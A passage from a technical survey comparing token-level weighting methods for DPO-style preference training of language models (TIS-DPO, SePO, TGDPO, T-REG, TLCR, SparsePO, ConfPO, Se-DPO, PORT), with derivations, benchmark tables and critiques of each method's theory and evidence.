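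Other methods avoid pairing tokens by position. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) compares every token in the chosen response with every token in the rejected one and matches them by meaning. Each token's weight is the total amount of matching it receives, and neither response has to be truncated. The reasoning is that the parts most relevant to the question tend to appear in both responses. This may hold for a factual answer but is doubtful when the preference depends on an insult that only one response contains.

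Developers can also build preference pairs that need no correction for differing prefixes. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes Pivotal Token Search, which Microsoft used to make DPO pairs for its phi-4 model. The search samples many continuations after successive tokens of a solution and looks for single tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct final answer. Each pair consists of a good and a bad next token after the same prefix. The method requires a great deal of sampling and works only where a program or another model can check whether the final answer is right.

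## Taking token weights from a second model

TDPO and TBPO do nothing to single out "stupid" as the word that spoiled the rejected response. Other methods get this information from a second model, which scores every token in the training pairs. The scores set token weights, and in the simplest case these multiply the log-ratios in DPO's margin:

$$m_w = \beta \left[ \sum_t w_t^+ a_t^+ - \sum_t w_t^- a_t^- \right]$$

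With every weight at 1, this is DPO.

Most of the results below come from two benchmarks in which a strong model judges a system's answers against those of a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general instructions, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder queries, some of which need coding or expert knowledge.

### Importance weights in TIS-DPO

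DPO treats all the tokens in a response equally, which would be right if they were equally good. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) defines ideal data as data in which the next token has the same expected reward after every prefix, and this reward is higher for chosen responses than for rejected ones. No real dataset is like this, so the paper uses importance sampling, a standard correction for a sample drawn from the wrong distribution. For example, if pensioners make up 40 per cent of a poll but only 20 per cent of the population, the pollster counts each pensioner's answer at half weight.

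Liu and colleagues prove that an ideal version of a dataset, if one exists, must give each token its real probability divided by

$$w_t = k\, e^{\mu r_t}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's reward and $k$ and $\mu$ (mu) are constants for a given prefix. Each token's advantage then counts $1/w_t$ times in the training objective. Solving that objective for the reward, as in DPO and TDPO, moves $w_t$ to the other side of the equation, where it multiplies the token's log-ratio. The result is the weighted margin above plus a weighted KL term like TDPO's. The paper prints the KL divergence in one direction in the main text and in the other in the appendix, but removing the term barely changed the results.

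The theory fits the method loosely, so the case for the weights rests mainly on the experiments. Equal expected rewards would require $\mu$ to vary from prefix to prefix, but Liu and colleagues fix it at 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. With those signs, dividing by $w_t$ gives an odd ideal, because it shifts the chosen data towards worse tokens and the rejected data towards better ones.

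The true token rewards are unknown, so Liu and colleagues estimate them with two models, one that favours good tokens ($\pi^+$) and one that favours bad tokens ($\pi^-$). The estimate is the log of the ratio of $\pi^+$'s probability for the token to $\pi^-$'s, clamped between −0.5 and 1.5. With $k$ at 1, a chosen token's weight can range from 0.61 to 4.48 and a rejected token's from 0.22 to 1.65.

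Suppose $\pi^+$ gives "fair" a probability of 20 per cent and $\pi^-$ gives it 5 per cent. The estimated reward is log 4, or 1.39, and the weight is 4. If the probabilities for "stupid" are 1 and 10 per cent, the estimated reward is −2.3, which the clamp raises to −0.5, and the weight is 1.65. "Question" has a weight of 1 if both models give it the same probability. The method therefore pushes "stupid" down harder than "question", though the clamp allows a much larger weight for a good word than for a bad one.

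The way to build the contrasting models that takes the least compute is to prompt a single model, once as a "harmless assistant" and once as a "harmful assistant". A second way is to fine-tune one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. A third is to train one copy with ordinary DPO and the other with DPO on swapped labels. The third method produced the sharpest contrast and the best results. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, it scored 7.3 on MT-Bench, against 6.6 for DPO, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to DPO's in 69.2 per cent of comparisons. The second method scored 6.9 and was preferred to DPO in 62.5 per cent.

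Both trained versions take about three times as much computation as DPO, which agrees with the times that Nguyen and colleagues measured. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained LLaMA 2 7B with DPO for three passes through a safety dataset. Its MT-Bench score rose from 4.1 to 4.2, compared with 4.3 for TIS-DPO after one pass. With equal computation, TIS-DPO was only slightly better than DPO in general quality, and its large gains were in harmlessness.

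Prompting needs no extra training, but it did not reliably help. On Mistral 7B, the prompted version won 48.9 and 47.6 per cent of comparisons with DPO on two datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training responses, which other models had written. When the model being trained wrote the responses itself, the prompted version scored 4.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.1 for DPO.

### Training on 30 per cent of the tokens

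TIS-DPO adjusts how much each token counts, whereas Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, discard most tokens. They had GPT-4 assign token rewards to sample responses and found that, on instruction-following data, the top 35.6 per cent of tokens in chosen responses accounted for 80 per cent of the reward.

Their method, SePO, starts by training a small "oracle" model. They fine-tune a base model, keep a frozen copy, and train the other copy with DPO. A token's score is its log-ratio, with the oracle in place of the policy and the frozen copy as the reference model. In each response pair, SePO keeps the 30 per cent of chosen tokens with the highest scores and the 30 per cent of rejected tokens with the lowest. The larger policy then trains on those tokens alone:

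$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SePO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{n^+} \sum_{t \in S^+} \log \pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid x, y_{<t}^+) - \frac{\beta}{n^-} \sum_{t \in S^-} \log \pi_\theta(y_t^- \mid x, y_{<t}^-) \right)$$

Here $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sets of selected tokens, and $n^+$ and $n^-$ are their sizes. This is SimPO's loss without the target margin, restricted to the selected tokens.

Yang and colleagues trained oracles of about 1 billion parameters on the 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in per cent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are length-controlled.

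| Policy | Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| | Arena-Hard | 10.2 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| | Arena-Hard | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat 13B | AlpacaEval 2 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| | Arena-Hard | 13.5 | 14.7 | 15.5 |

SimPO is the more informative comparison because its loss is so similar to SePO's. On the LLaMA models, SePO scores only about one point higher, and even that lead may not come from dropping tokens. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens kept from 10 to 50 per cent, the 7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.4 to 14.8 per cent, and it stayed near 14.7 when they kept more. Training on half the tokens therefore worked about as well as training on more, but not clearly better. Dropping tokens also saves little computation, since the policy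 must still process the whole response to predict the selected tokens.

SePO's more practical advantage is that the oracle can be much smaller than the policy. A 410-million-parameter Pythia oracle selected tokens for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, 16.8 times its size, and the policy reached a win rate of 13 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, level with DPO. This is a form of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The oracle can be too small, however, and with a 70-million-parameter oracle the win rate was under 6 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent before preference training.

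Selecting tokens also helped when the data were poor. On HH, an older and lower-quality preference dataset, DPO lowered the 13B model's Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0 to 10.6 per cent, while SePO raised it to 13.6.

This method adds one training run for a small model and one scoring pass over the data. But the oracle and the policy need the same tokeniser, which rules out many convenient pairings.

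SePO did less well when Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) re-ran it in *T-REG*. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 48.5 to 47.0 per cent, but lost on Arena-Hard, by 35.9 to 33.1. On Gemma 2 9B, the model trained with SePO degenerated despite extensive tuning. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they report searching SePO's recommended settings, so SePO's advantage may not carry over to newer models.

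### How TGDPO uses a DPO model's rewards

TGDPO keeps every token and uses a scoring model to raise or lower beta at each one. In its practical version, a developer first trains a complete DPO model and reads off each token's reward $\hat r_t$, which is that model's beta times its log-ratio for the token. A second run then trains a new policy with the weighted margin $m_w$, where

$$w_t^+ = 1 + \alpha \hat r_t, \qquad w_t^- = 1 - \alpha \hat r_t$$

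and $\alpha$ (alpha) sets the strength of the guidance. A good token in a chosen response gets a weight above 1, as does a bad token in a rejected response. A good token that happens to be in a rejected response gets a weight below 1, so training pushes it down less.

The loss in *TGDPO* is a sensible design, but the derivation does not justify it. The derivation puts a token-specific beta into the per-token objective, which leaves a normalising constant at every prefix. The paper removes these constants on the grounds that they do not depend on the policy and so cannot change which policy is best. This holds for a single pair, but training averages the loss over many pairs. A different constant in each pair changes the weight of that pair's gradient, and therefore which policy minimises the average. The paper's argument would also imply that SimPO's target margin has no effect, yet its experiments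 include a search for the margin's best value.

For the main experiments, each model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as the pair. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and the ArmoRM reward model, TGDPO beat DPO by 42.5 to 40.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 (without length control) and by 40.5 to 36.2 on Arena-Hard. With Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, it won by 35.8 to 29.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and by 25.4 to 23.2 on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, the 8B model scored lower with TGDPO than with DPO, at 7.9 against 8.2. TGDPO adds roughly a second DPO run, plus the scoring.

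The published settings leave it unclear how much the weights contribute. In one Llama 3 8B experiment, alpha was 0.5 and the scoring model's beta was 0.01. If that model's log-ratio for "stupid" were −2, the weight would be 1.01. Weights so close to 1 should make TGDPO almost identical to DPO with the same training beta of 0.1, but DPO with that beta reached 34.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and TGDPO reached 43.9. Either the log-ratios were far larger than in this example or something besides the weights affected the result. Printing the weights would help anyone reproducing the method to check this before trusting the result.

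### Asking the model to rewrite its own answer

A developer could avoid training a scoring model by prompting an existing model to grade each token. But in an experiment in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, a model prompted to write a score from 1 to 5 for every token produced malformed reports and lost track of tokens. T-REG uses the model's probabilities instead of written scores.

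The scorer in T-REG is the reference model itself under two prompts. Each prompt contains the question and the finished answer. One asks for a closely similar answer that is more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and the other asks for a worse one. The model does not actually write either revision. Zhou and colleagues feed it the original answer and record the probability of each token under the "better" prompt, $p_b$, and under the "worse" prompt, $p_w$. The token's reward is

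$$\hat r_t = \frac{p_b}{p_b + p_w} - 0.5$$

which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If "stupid" has a probability of 2 per cent under the "better" prompt and 18 per cent under the "worse" one, its reward is −0.4.

Zhou and colleagues keep the DPO loss and add a term that raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of tokens with negative ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-REG}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\beta\,\sigma(-m) \sum_{t} \hat r_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

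The sum covers both responses, and training treats $\sigma(-m)$ in the added term as a constant. Adding the two gradients gives each chosen token the weight $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ and each rejected token the weight $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$. These weights have the same form as TGDPO's, but the rewards come from a different source and the shared factor comes from the unweighted margin. Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, so the weights stay between 0.75 and 1.25. "Stupid" would get a weight of at most 1.2.

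On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with pairs built the same way as TGDPO's, the method achieved a length-controlled win rate of 50.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 47.0 for DPO, and a win rate of 40.3 per cent on Arena-Hard, against 35.9. The gains on Gemma 2 9B were smaller, with win rates of 70.3 against 68.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 60.2 against 58.6 on Arena-Hard. The method needs two extra forward passes per response but no additional training.

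Prompting worked well for T-REG, but the prompted version of TIS-DPO had weak results. One likely reason is that T-REG trained on answers the model had written itself, and TIS-DPO's prompts also worked on such answers. T-REG's prompts also refer to the particular answer instead of assigning the model a general character.

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ also matters because it shrinks the added term as the policy learns to rank a pair. With token rewards but without this factor, T-REG scored 48.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.1 on Arena-Hard, about the same as DPO.

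### Token labels from GPT-4's edits

*TLCR* (2024) describes a method that learns token rewards from corrections. GPT-4 receives the prompt and both responses, and rewrites the rejected response with as few changes as possible to better fit the preference. An edit-distance algorithm then compares the two versions. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced get a negative label, tokens it added get a positive one, and the rest are neutral. If GPT-4 changed "That is a stupid question" to "That is a fair question", "stupid" would get a negative label, "fair" a positive one, and the other words a neutral one.

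A discriminator model learns from these labels to estimate the probability $D$ that a token is positive given the text before it. Neutral tokens have a target of 0.5. The reward for a token is $2D - 1$, which runs from −1 to 1, so a confident judgement gives a reward of larger magnitude than a doubtful one. The discriminator can score new text without further calls to GPT-4.

TLCR uses its rewards in PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm of conventional RLHF, rather than in a DPO loss. PPO generates new responses during training. TLCR needs both positive and negative rewards. With only positive rewards, the model wrote longer answers, which earned more reward, and with only negative rewards it wrote shorter ones.

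In tests with LLaMA 2 7B on the HH data, TLCR averaged 5.04 on MT-Bench over three runs, against 4.33 for DPO. PPO with an ordinary whole-response reward scored 4.68, so about half of TLCR's lead over DPO came from switching to PPO. With fixed rewards of −1, 0 and 1 instead of graded ones, TLCR scored 4.89. PPO with a whole-response reward model trained on GPT-4's rewrites scored only 4.21, so the rewrites alone were not enough.

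This procedure needs the most resources of the five. GPT-4 had to edit about 45,000 pairs, the reward-modelling share of the data, and another 7B model had to be trained as the discriminator before PPO could begin. The discriminator matched 81.4 per cent of GPT-4's token labels on held-out data, but this does not show how often people would mark the same words.

### When the scoring model is wrong

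All these methods depend on the scoring model. *PORT* (2026) argues that TIS-DPO's auxiliary model adds computation and may generalise badly. The scorer's errors are also unlikely to average out, because a scorer that wrongly gives a harmless word a low score may do so in every pair that contains it. A scorer trained with DPO on the same pairs can also inherit the faults of DPO's token values, such as failing to single out the numbers that decide an arithmetic answer.

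TIS-DPO's ablation seems to show that bad weights are worse than weighting all tokens equally. With LLaMA 2 7B, the MT-Bench score was 4.3 with estimated weights, 4.1 with equal weights and 3.8 with random ones. But the test may exaggerate the harm. Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as numbers between the clamping limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If they drew them uniformly, about a quarter were negative and reversed the direction of training at those tokens, which TIS-DPO's estimated weights cannot do.

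SePO provides stronger evidence, because the errors came from a real scorer. Yang and colleagues trained oracles on random fractions of UltraFeedback. When the oracle was trained on less than 40 per cent of the data, the 1.1B policy performed worse than before preference training. The threshold was 50 per cent for the 7B policy and 70 per cent for the 13B one. They also offer a proof that an oracle trained on a subset underestimates rewards on average, but the proof gives little reassurance, because SePO depends on how the oracle ranks the tokens within a response.

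A poor scorer harmed TGDPO much less. When the scorers were two DPO models with win rates of 34.8 and 41.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, the resulting policies reached 42.8 and 43.9 per cent. Weights close to 1 would explain this, since they limit the scorer's effect. Yet in another experiment, on a Llama 3 8B model trained only with SFT, TGDPO reached 12.8 per cent with a DPO model's rewards and 26.9 per cent with a SimPO model's. The two runs also used different values of alpha and beta, so the scorer may not account for the whole gap.

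Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by putting DPO-derived rewards into T-REG. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell only from 50.8 to 49.8 per cent, but Arena-Hard fell from 40.3 to 36.9, close to DPO's 35.9. With the weaker source of rewards, T-REG lost most of its advantage over DPO on the harder benchmark. When weights are kept between 0.75 and 1.25, a mistaken score can change a token's effect on training by at most a quarter, whereas in SePO it can exclude the token altogether.

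None of these experiments directly measures how often the scores are right. Zhou and colleagues knew of no benchmark for token rewards and gave three examples instead. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the words that made a response harmless, then checked where those words ranked among TIS-DPO's weights. The words' average percentile was 88.3 when the contrasting models were trained with DPO, 77.8 when they were fine-tuned and 69.1 when they were created with prompts. The three methods' results followed the same order. This supports the view that better scores lead to better training, but the check covered only safety data and relied on GPT-4's choice of words.

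The same weights also tended to grow towards the end of long responses, whether the response was chosen or rejected. Multiplying each weight by 0.995 for every preceding token raised the MT-Bench score from 4.3 to 4.4. Plotting the average weight against position is a quick way to check any scorer for this fault.

Most of these methods fix each token's score before training, so even scores that were accurate at first can go out of date as the policy changes. Zhao and colleagues found a large gap between a version of their method with fixed token weights and one that updated them during training.

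## Taking token weights from the model in training or its reference copy

DPO already runs both the policy and the reference model on every pair, and several methods take their token weights from one or both of these models instead of from a separate scorer. They base the weights on the models' internal activations, the probabilities the models assign, or the gap that opens between the two models during training.

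### SparsePO's weights on reward and drift

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, start from TDPO's objective and attach a weight to its KL penalty. They wanted to hold only some tokens close to the reference model and let the rest vary more freely. At each prefix, their method seeks the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s_t, z)\big] - \beta\, w(s_t)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

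The weight $w(s_t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the prompt and the text so far, so each position in effect has its own beta, $\beta\, w(s_t)$. The steps that led to TDPO's loss now give

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s_t, y_t) = \beta\, w(s_t)\,\big(a_t + k_t\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the token log-ratio and $k_t$ is the forward KL divergence at that position. One weight therefore multiplies both the token's reward and its KL term. Christopoulou and colleagues call this a shared mask. They also try independent masks, with a weight $u_t$ for the reward and another, $d_t$, for the KL term, which the derivation does not cover. With TDPO's KL term, the loss would be

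$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta \sum_t \big(u_t^+ a_t^+ + d_t^+ k_t^+\big) - \beta \sum_t \big(u_t^- a_t^- + d_t^- k_t^-\big) \Big)$$

If every weight is 1, this is TDPO1.

A token with both weights at zero contributes nothing to the loss, so training doesn't directly raise or lower its probability or keep the policy near the reference model at that position. The probability can still change, because updates for other tokens alter the same parameters. Independent masks also allow a developer to raise or lower a token's probability without applying the KL term there, or to keep the KL term at a position where the word itself doesn't matter.

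In the original objective, a zero weight has a different effect. It removes the penalty but leaves the advantage, so the policy would put all its probability on the best token. The derivation avoids this by requiring every weight to be slightly above zero, but the learned weights do reach zero.

Suppose the masks keep only "fair" and "stupid" in the worked pair from the earlier sections. The two words follow the same text, so their KL terms are equal and cancel, which leaves a margin of 0.1 × (0.6 + 2.0) = 0.26, compared with 0.3 for DPO. The loss is 0.572 and the shared factor is 0.435. Each of the two words gets a push of 0.0435, slightly more than DPO's 0.0426, and "question" gets none. In this example, the mask helps by sparing the harmless word, but it barely speeds up the correction of "stupid".

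A weight that depends only on the preceding text is the same for "fair" and "stupid" after "That is a". It can make that position count more in training, and the preference label then determines which word's probability to raise. In the loss, however, Christopoulou and colleagues write the weight as a function of the token itself. Such a weight could differ between the two words, but the derivation would no longer hold exactly, because it requires the same weight for every possible next token.

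### A reversed KL term

The loss printed in the 2024 text of *SparsePO* has a different KL term from the one above. The table compares it with TDPO1's.

| | TDPO1 | SparsePO as printed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the KL divergence | Forward, from reference model to policy | Reverse, from policy to reference model |
| Drift along the chosen response | Lowers the loss | Raises the loss |
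| Drift along the rejected response | Raises the loss | Lowers the loss |

The difference comes from one step in the appendix. The average log-ratio over tokens drawn from the reference model equals minus the forward KL divergence, as in the derivation by Zeng and colleagues, but Christopoulou and colleagues replace it with plus the reverse KL divergence. The printed formula is therefore not equivalent to TDPO when all weights are 1, although they state that it is.

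The change matters because Zeng and colleagues designed TDPO to restrain drift along rejected responses, whereas the printed SparsePO loss rewards that drift. In the worked pair, with KL sums of 1.0 for the chosen response and 3.0 for the rejected one, TDPO1's logit was 0.1. If the reverse KL sums were the same, SparsePO's logit would be 0.5 with all weights at 1. SparsePO's models often drifted further from the reference model than the baselines did, but looser masks could have the same effect, so we can't tell from the drift which formula the code used.

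Christopoulou and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, and the revised version appeared in Findings of EMNLP 2025. The new abstract reports higher win rates in summarisation and dialogue. Anyone implementing the method can test the KL term by setting every weight to 1 and checking that the loss matches TDPO1's on a few pairs.

### Fixed and learned masks

SparsePO's simpler variant, MaPO, computes its token weights from the reference model's activations instead of learning them. At each token, it averages each activation function's output across dimensions. It then standardises these averages over the response by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The token's weight is the average of the standardised values over the feed-forward, attention and residual parts of every layer. MaPO uses the same weight for the reward and the KL term.

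A response gets the same weights whether raters chose it or rejected it, so the method relies on strongly activated tokens also being the ones that matter to people. The method also seems to lack a step, because the 2024 text gives the weights a range of 0 to 1 but doesn't specify how to bring the standardised values into it. Those values average zero over a response, so some must be negative unless all are zero, and a negative weight would reverse the direction of training at that token.

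The learned variant adds a small network that reads the reference model's hidden states, which are the vectors that represent each token inside the model. For each layer $l$, it computes

$$w_t^{(l)} = \text{ReLU}\big(h_t^{(l)} \cdot v^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\big)$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, $v^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are learned parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A final linear layer and another ReLU combine the values from all layers into one weight. The ReLU is what makes the mask sparse. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate networks for chosen and rejected responses, but these overfitted, so both now use the same one. They discard the network after training.

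The mask network learns from the preference loss itself. Leaving the KL term aside, the gradient raises the weight of a chosen token when its log-ratio is positive and lowers it when the log-ratio is negative. For rejected tokens, the signs are reversed. The network can therefore reduce the loss by masking tokens on which the policy has moved the wrong way, even though those are the tokens that need correcting. It can also enlarge weights that already help, since a ReLU has no upper limit. Christopoulou and colleagues apply weight decay to the mask network, and in their dialogue experiments also an L1 penalty. Both discourage large values, but neither prevents the network from masking tokens that need correcting.

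The masks changed considerably during training. On film reviews, the independent reward mask began with about 80 per cent of its weights at zero, and in some runs this fell to 20 per cent by the end. Beta affected the sparsity of both masks, so changing it alters which tokens count as well as how far the policy can move. In the objective used by Christopoulou and colleagues, a zero weight in the KL mask removes the penalty on divergence, although they interpret a sparser mask as allowing fewer tokens to diverge. The lower drift they observed with sparser masks may be due to the higher beta.

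An ablation on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model gives only weak support for the learned weights. The average score on a set of reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks was 8.14 with a learned mask, 7.51 with random weights between 0 and 1, and 7.01 with a learned mask whose weights could only be 0 or 1. But changing only the mask's weight decay moved the average between 7.46 and 8.14, a slightly larger gap than the one between learned and random weights. Random weights also scored higher on four of the five benchmarks that did not test instruction-following. The comparison did not include equal weights, so it doesn't show whether any of the masks helped.

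### Training on the least predictable tokens

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, use a simpler rule that needs no additional network. They keep a token only if the policy's probability for it is no higher than the average token probability in the same response:

$$p_t \leq \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} p_i$$

The loss is SimPO's, with the log-probability averaged over only the selected tokens. The policy already computes all these probabilities for SimPO, so the selection adds no model runs. The selection changes as the policy changes.

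Suppose the policy gives the words of the rejected response, "That is a stupid question", probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so ConfPO keeps the two words below it, "That" and "stupid". In the chosen response, "That is a fair question", the first three probabilities are the same, "fair" has 0.3 and "question" has 0.8. The average is 0.52, so ConfPO keeps "That" and "fair". "That" has a low probability because it opens the sentence, which is unrelated to the preference. Its contribution cancels here because both responses have two selected tokens, but it would not cancel if one response had more selected tokens than the other.

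The idea comes partly from psycholinguistics, where surprisal theory holds that less predictable words convey more information. In an example by Yoon and colleagues, a model has to put five numbers in descending order and name the first. The rule selects "1", which is the wrong final answer. When a number such as 22 takes two tokens, the rule may select the first digit and skip the second, which is easy to guess.

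The other part of the argument is about gradients. Yoon and colleagues measured the gradient of each token's log-probability and found that most were small but a few were very large. Unlikely tokens tended to have the large gradients, which fits the 2(1 − p) rule from Dutulescu and colleagues. Measuring gradients directly would require a separate backward pass for each token, whereas the token's probability is already available.

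A token with a large gradient has a strong effect on training, but not necessarily a good one. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained models with SimPO on all tokens, on only the high-probability tokens, and on only the low-probability tokens. All three models learned to rank the training pairs accurately. On AlpacaEval 2, training on only the high-probability tokens either didn't improve the model or made it slightly worse, while training on only the low-probability tokens worked better than training on all tokens.

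ConfPO used about 40 per cent of tokens at the start of the main runs. By the end, it used 45 per cent for Mistral 7B and 49 per cent for Llama 3 8B. The table gives win rates in per cent, with SimPO's first and ConfPO's second.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 27.1 → 28.9 | 23.4 → 26.7 | 13.8 → 16.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 37.0 → 39.1 | 37.3 → 38.4 | 21.0 → 22.4 |
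| Llama-3-Base 8B | 27.0 → 28.3 | 25.7 → 32.7 | 21.1 → 23.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 48.8 → 49.1 | 44.4 → 45.0 | 32.6 → 32.8 |

On Llama-3-Base, ConfPO raised the raw win rate by 7.0 points but the length-controlled rate by only 1.3, so most of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. But on Mistral-Instruct, the length-controlled gain was larger than the raw gain. On Llama-3-Instruct, ConfPO made almost no difference by any measure.

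Choosing the right tokens seems to matter. When Yoon and colleagues selected the same share of tokens at random, the length-controlled win rate was 24.0 per cent on Llama-3-Base and 23.3 per cent on Mistral-Base, about three to four points below SimPO with all tokens. This control is more informative than SparsePO's because random selection clearly did worse than using all tokens.

The rule also works with DPO. On Llama-3-Base, it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 25.4 to 29.4 per cent and the raw rate from 23.9 to 27.5, so longer answers can't explain the improvement. However, the DPO models were existing checkpoints from Meng and colleagues, so some of the difference may come from the training set-up. Settings also differed in the SimPO comparison, where SimPO used those from its original paper and ConfPO generally had a lower beta and a higher target margin.

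Yoon and colleagues also report less over-optimisation than with SimPO, which they attribute to spending less drift on unimportant tokens.

### Weights that follow the policy's own progress

Se-DPO, the method from Zhao and colleagues, takes its weights from the log-ratios that DPO builds up during training. The difficulty is that a large log-ratio may reflect a learned preference or just noise. Zhao and colleagues treat each token's reward as a true value $r_t$ plus noise with variance $v_t$. They look for weights that minimise the noise in the weighted sum while keeping a fixed total of weighted reward magnitudes. If the noise at different tokens is independent, the answer is

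$$w_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{v_t}$$

A token with a reward of 2 and a noise variance of 4 should therefore get half the weight of a token with a reward of 1 and a variance of 1.

Neither quantity is observable. Zhao and colleagues estimate the reward by beta times the log-ratio. For the noise they use the reference model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token. The simple ratio becomes unstable when the entropy is near zero, so a small neural network learns to turn the two numbers into a weight. Se-DPO begins with ordinary DPO for a warm-up period, because all the log-ratios start at zero. It then recalculates the weights at every step and rescales them to average 1 within each response.

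Ignoring entropy, weights proportional to the log-ratios in the worked pair would be 3.75 for "fair" and 1.25 for the "question" after it, and 4.55 for "stupid" and 0.45 for the other "question". With the weights held fixed, the push on "stupid" would be ten times that on the word after it, whereas DPO pushes both equally. But the margin would rise from 0.3 to 1.17, so the shared factor would fall from 0.426 to 0.237 and the pair's influence on training would fade sooner.

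The scheme is self-reinforcing because a token whose probability has already moved gets a larger weight and so moves more. The weight depends on the size of the log-ratio, not its sign, so it also grows when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. The warm-up and the entropy signal reduce but don't eliminate the risk of amplifying an early mistake.

Zhao and colleagues link these weights to the KL penalty incorrectly. If position $t$ has its own coefficient $\beta_t$, its reward is $\beta_t$ times the log-ratio, as in SparsePO. The weight relative to DPO should then be $\beta_t/\beta$, but they use $\beta/\beta_t$. Their loss is still a usable weighted form of DPO, but a large weight does not correspond to a weaker penalty on drift, which was their reason for varying beta.

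The experiments built their preference pairs the same way as TGDPO's. The AlpacaEval 2 figures in the table are raw win rates. For the two smaller models, Se-DPO used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

| Model and reward model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | DPO | 41.7 | 30.4 | 8.0 |
| | TGDPO | 43.9 | 34.3 | 8.0 |
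| | Se-DPO | 47.2 | 42.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| | TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| | Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ArmoRM | DPO | 29.6 | 23.2 | 7.9 |
| | TGDPO | 35.8 | 25.4 | 8.1 |
| | Se-DPO | 34.2 | 28.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8 | 26.4 | 8.0 |
| | TGDPO | 43.0 | 30.7 | 8.1 |
| | Se-DPO | 44.4 | 29.6 | 7.9 |

The results on the 8B model are hard to accept at face value. With ArmoRM, Se-DPO scored 9.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but its MT-Bench score of 6.9 was one point below the model's score before preference training. The method may have improved single answers but worsened the follow-up answers that MT-Bench also tests. Longer answers could also explain part of the AlpacaEval gain, since the scores are not adjusted for length. On the smaller models, Se-DPO and TGDPO each won about half of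 the comparisons.

A version of Se-DPO with fixed weights scored 41.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 in the ArmoRM experiment, close to DPO's 40.8. In a separate run, only about a third of the tokens that ranked in the top fifth by weight early in training still ranked there at the end.

### Weights for unreliable labels

The methods so far assume that the preference labels are correct. *PORT* (Preference Optimization via Robust Token-Level Reweighting) assumes that many are wrong, citing estimates of 20 to 40 per cent in commonly used datasets. When a label is wrong, training pushes every token in the pair in the wrong direction, and the tokens with the largest gradients do the most damage.

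The paper measures the damage as gradient bias, meaning the difference between the average gradient on the noisy labels and the average on the true ones. Reducing a token's weight lowers the bias from wrong labels but also distorts the signal from right ones. The paper derives an upper bound on each effect and minimises a combination of the two, which gives

$$w_t \propto e^{-\lambda\, \eta\, G_t}$$

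Here $\eta$ (eta) is the probability that the pair's label is wrong, $G_t$ is the size of the gradient at position $t$, and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the strength of the correction. When $\lambda$ is zero, all weights are equal.

The correction doesn't always help. If a fixed share of labels is flipped at random, the paper's guarantee holds only when that share exceeds the average probability that the model assigns to the wrong ordering. That average starts at 0.5. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, it must fall below 0.3 before the guarantee applies. The theory therefore supports reducing weights late in training, but the method uses its weights from the start.

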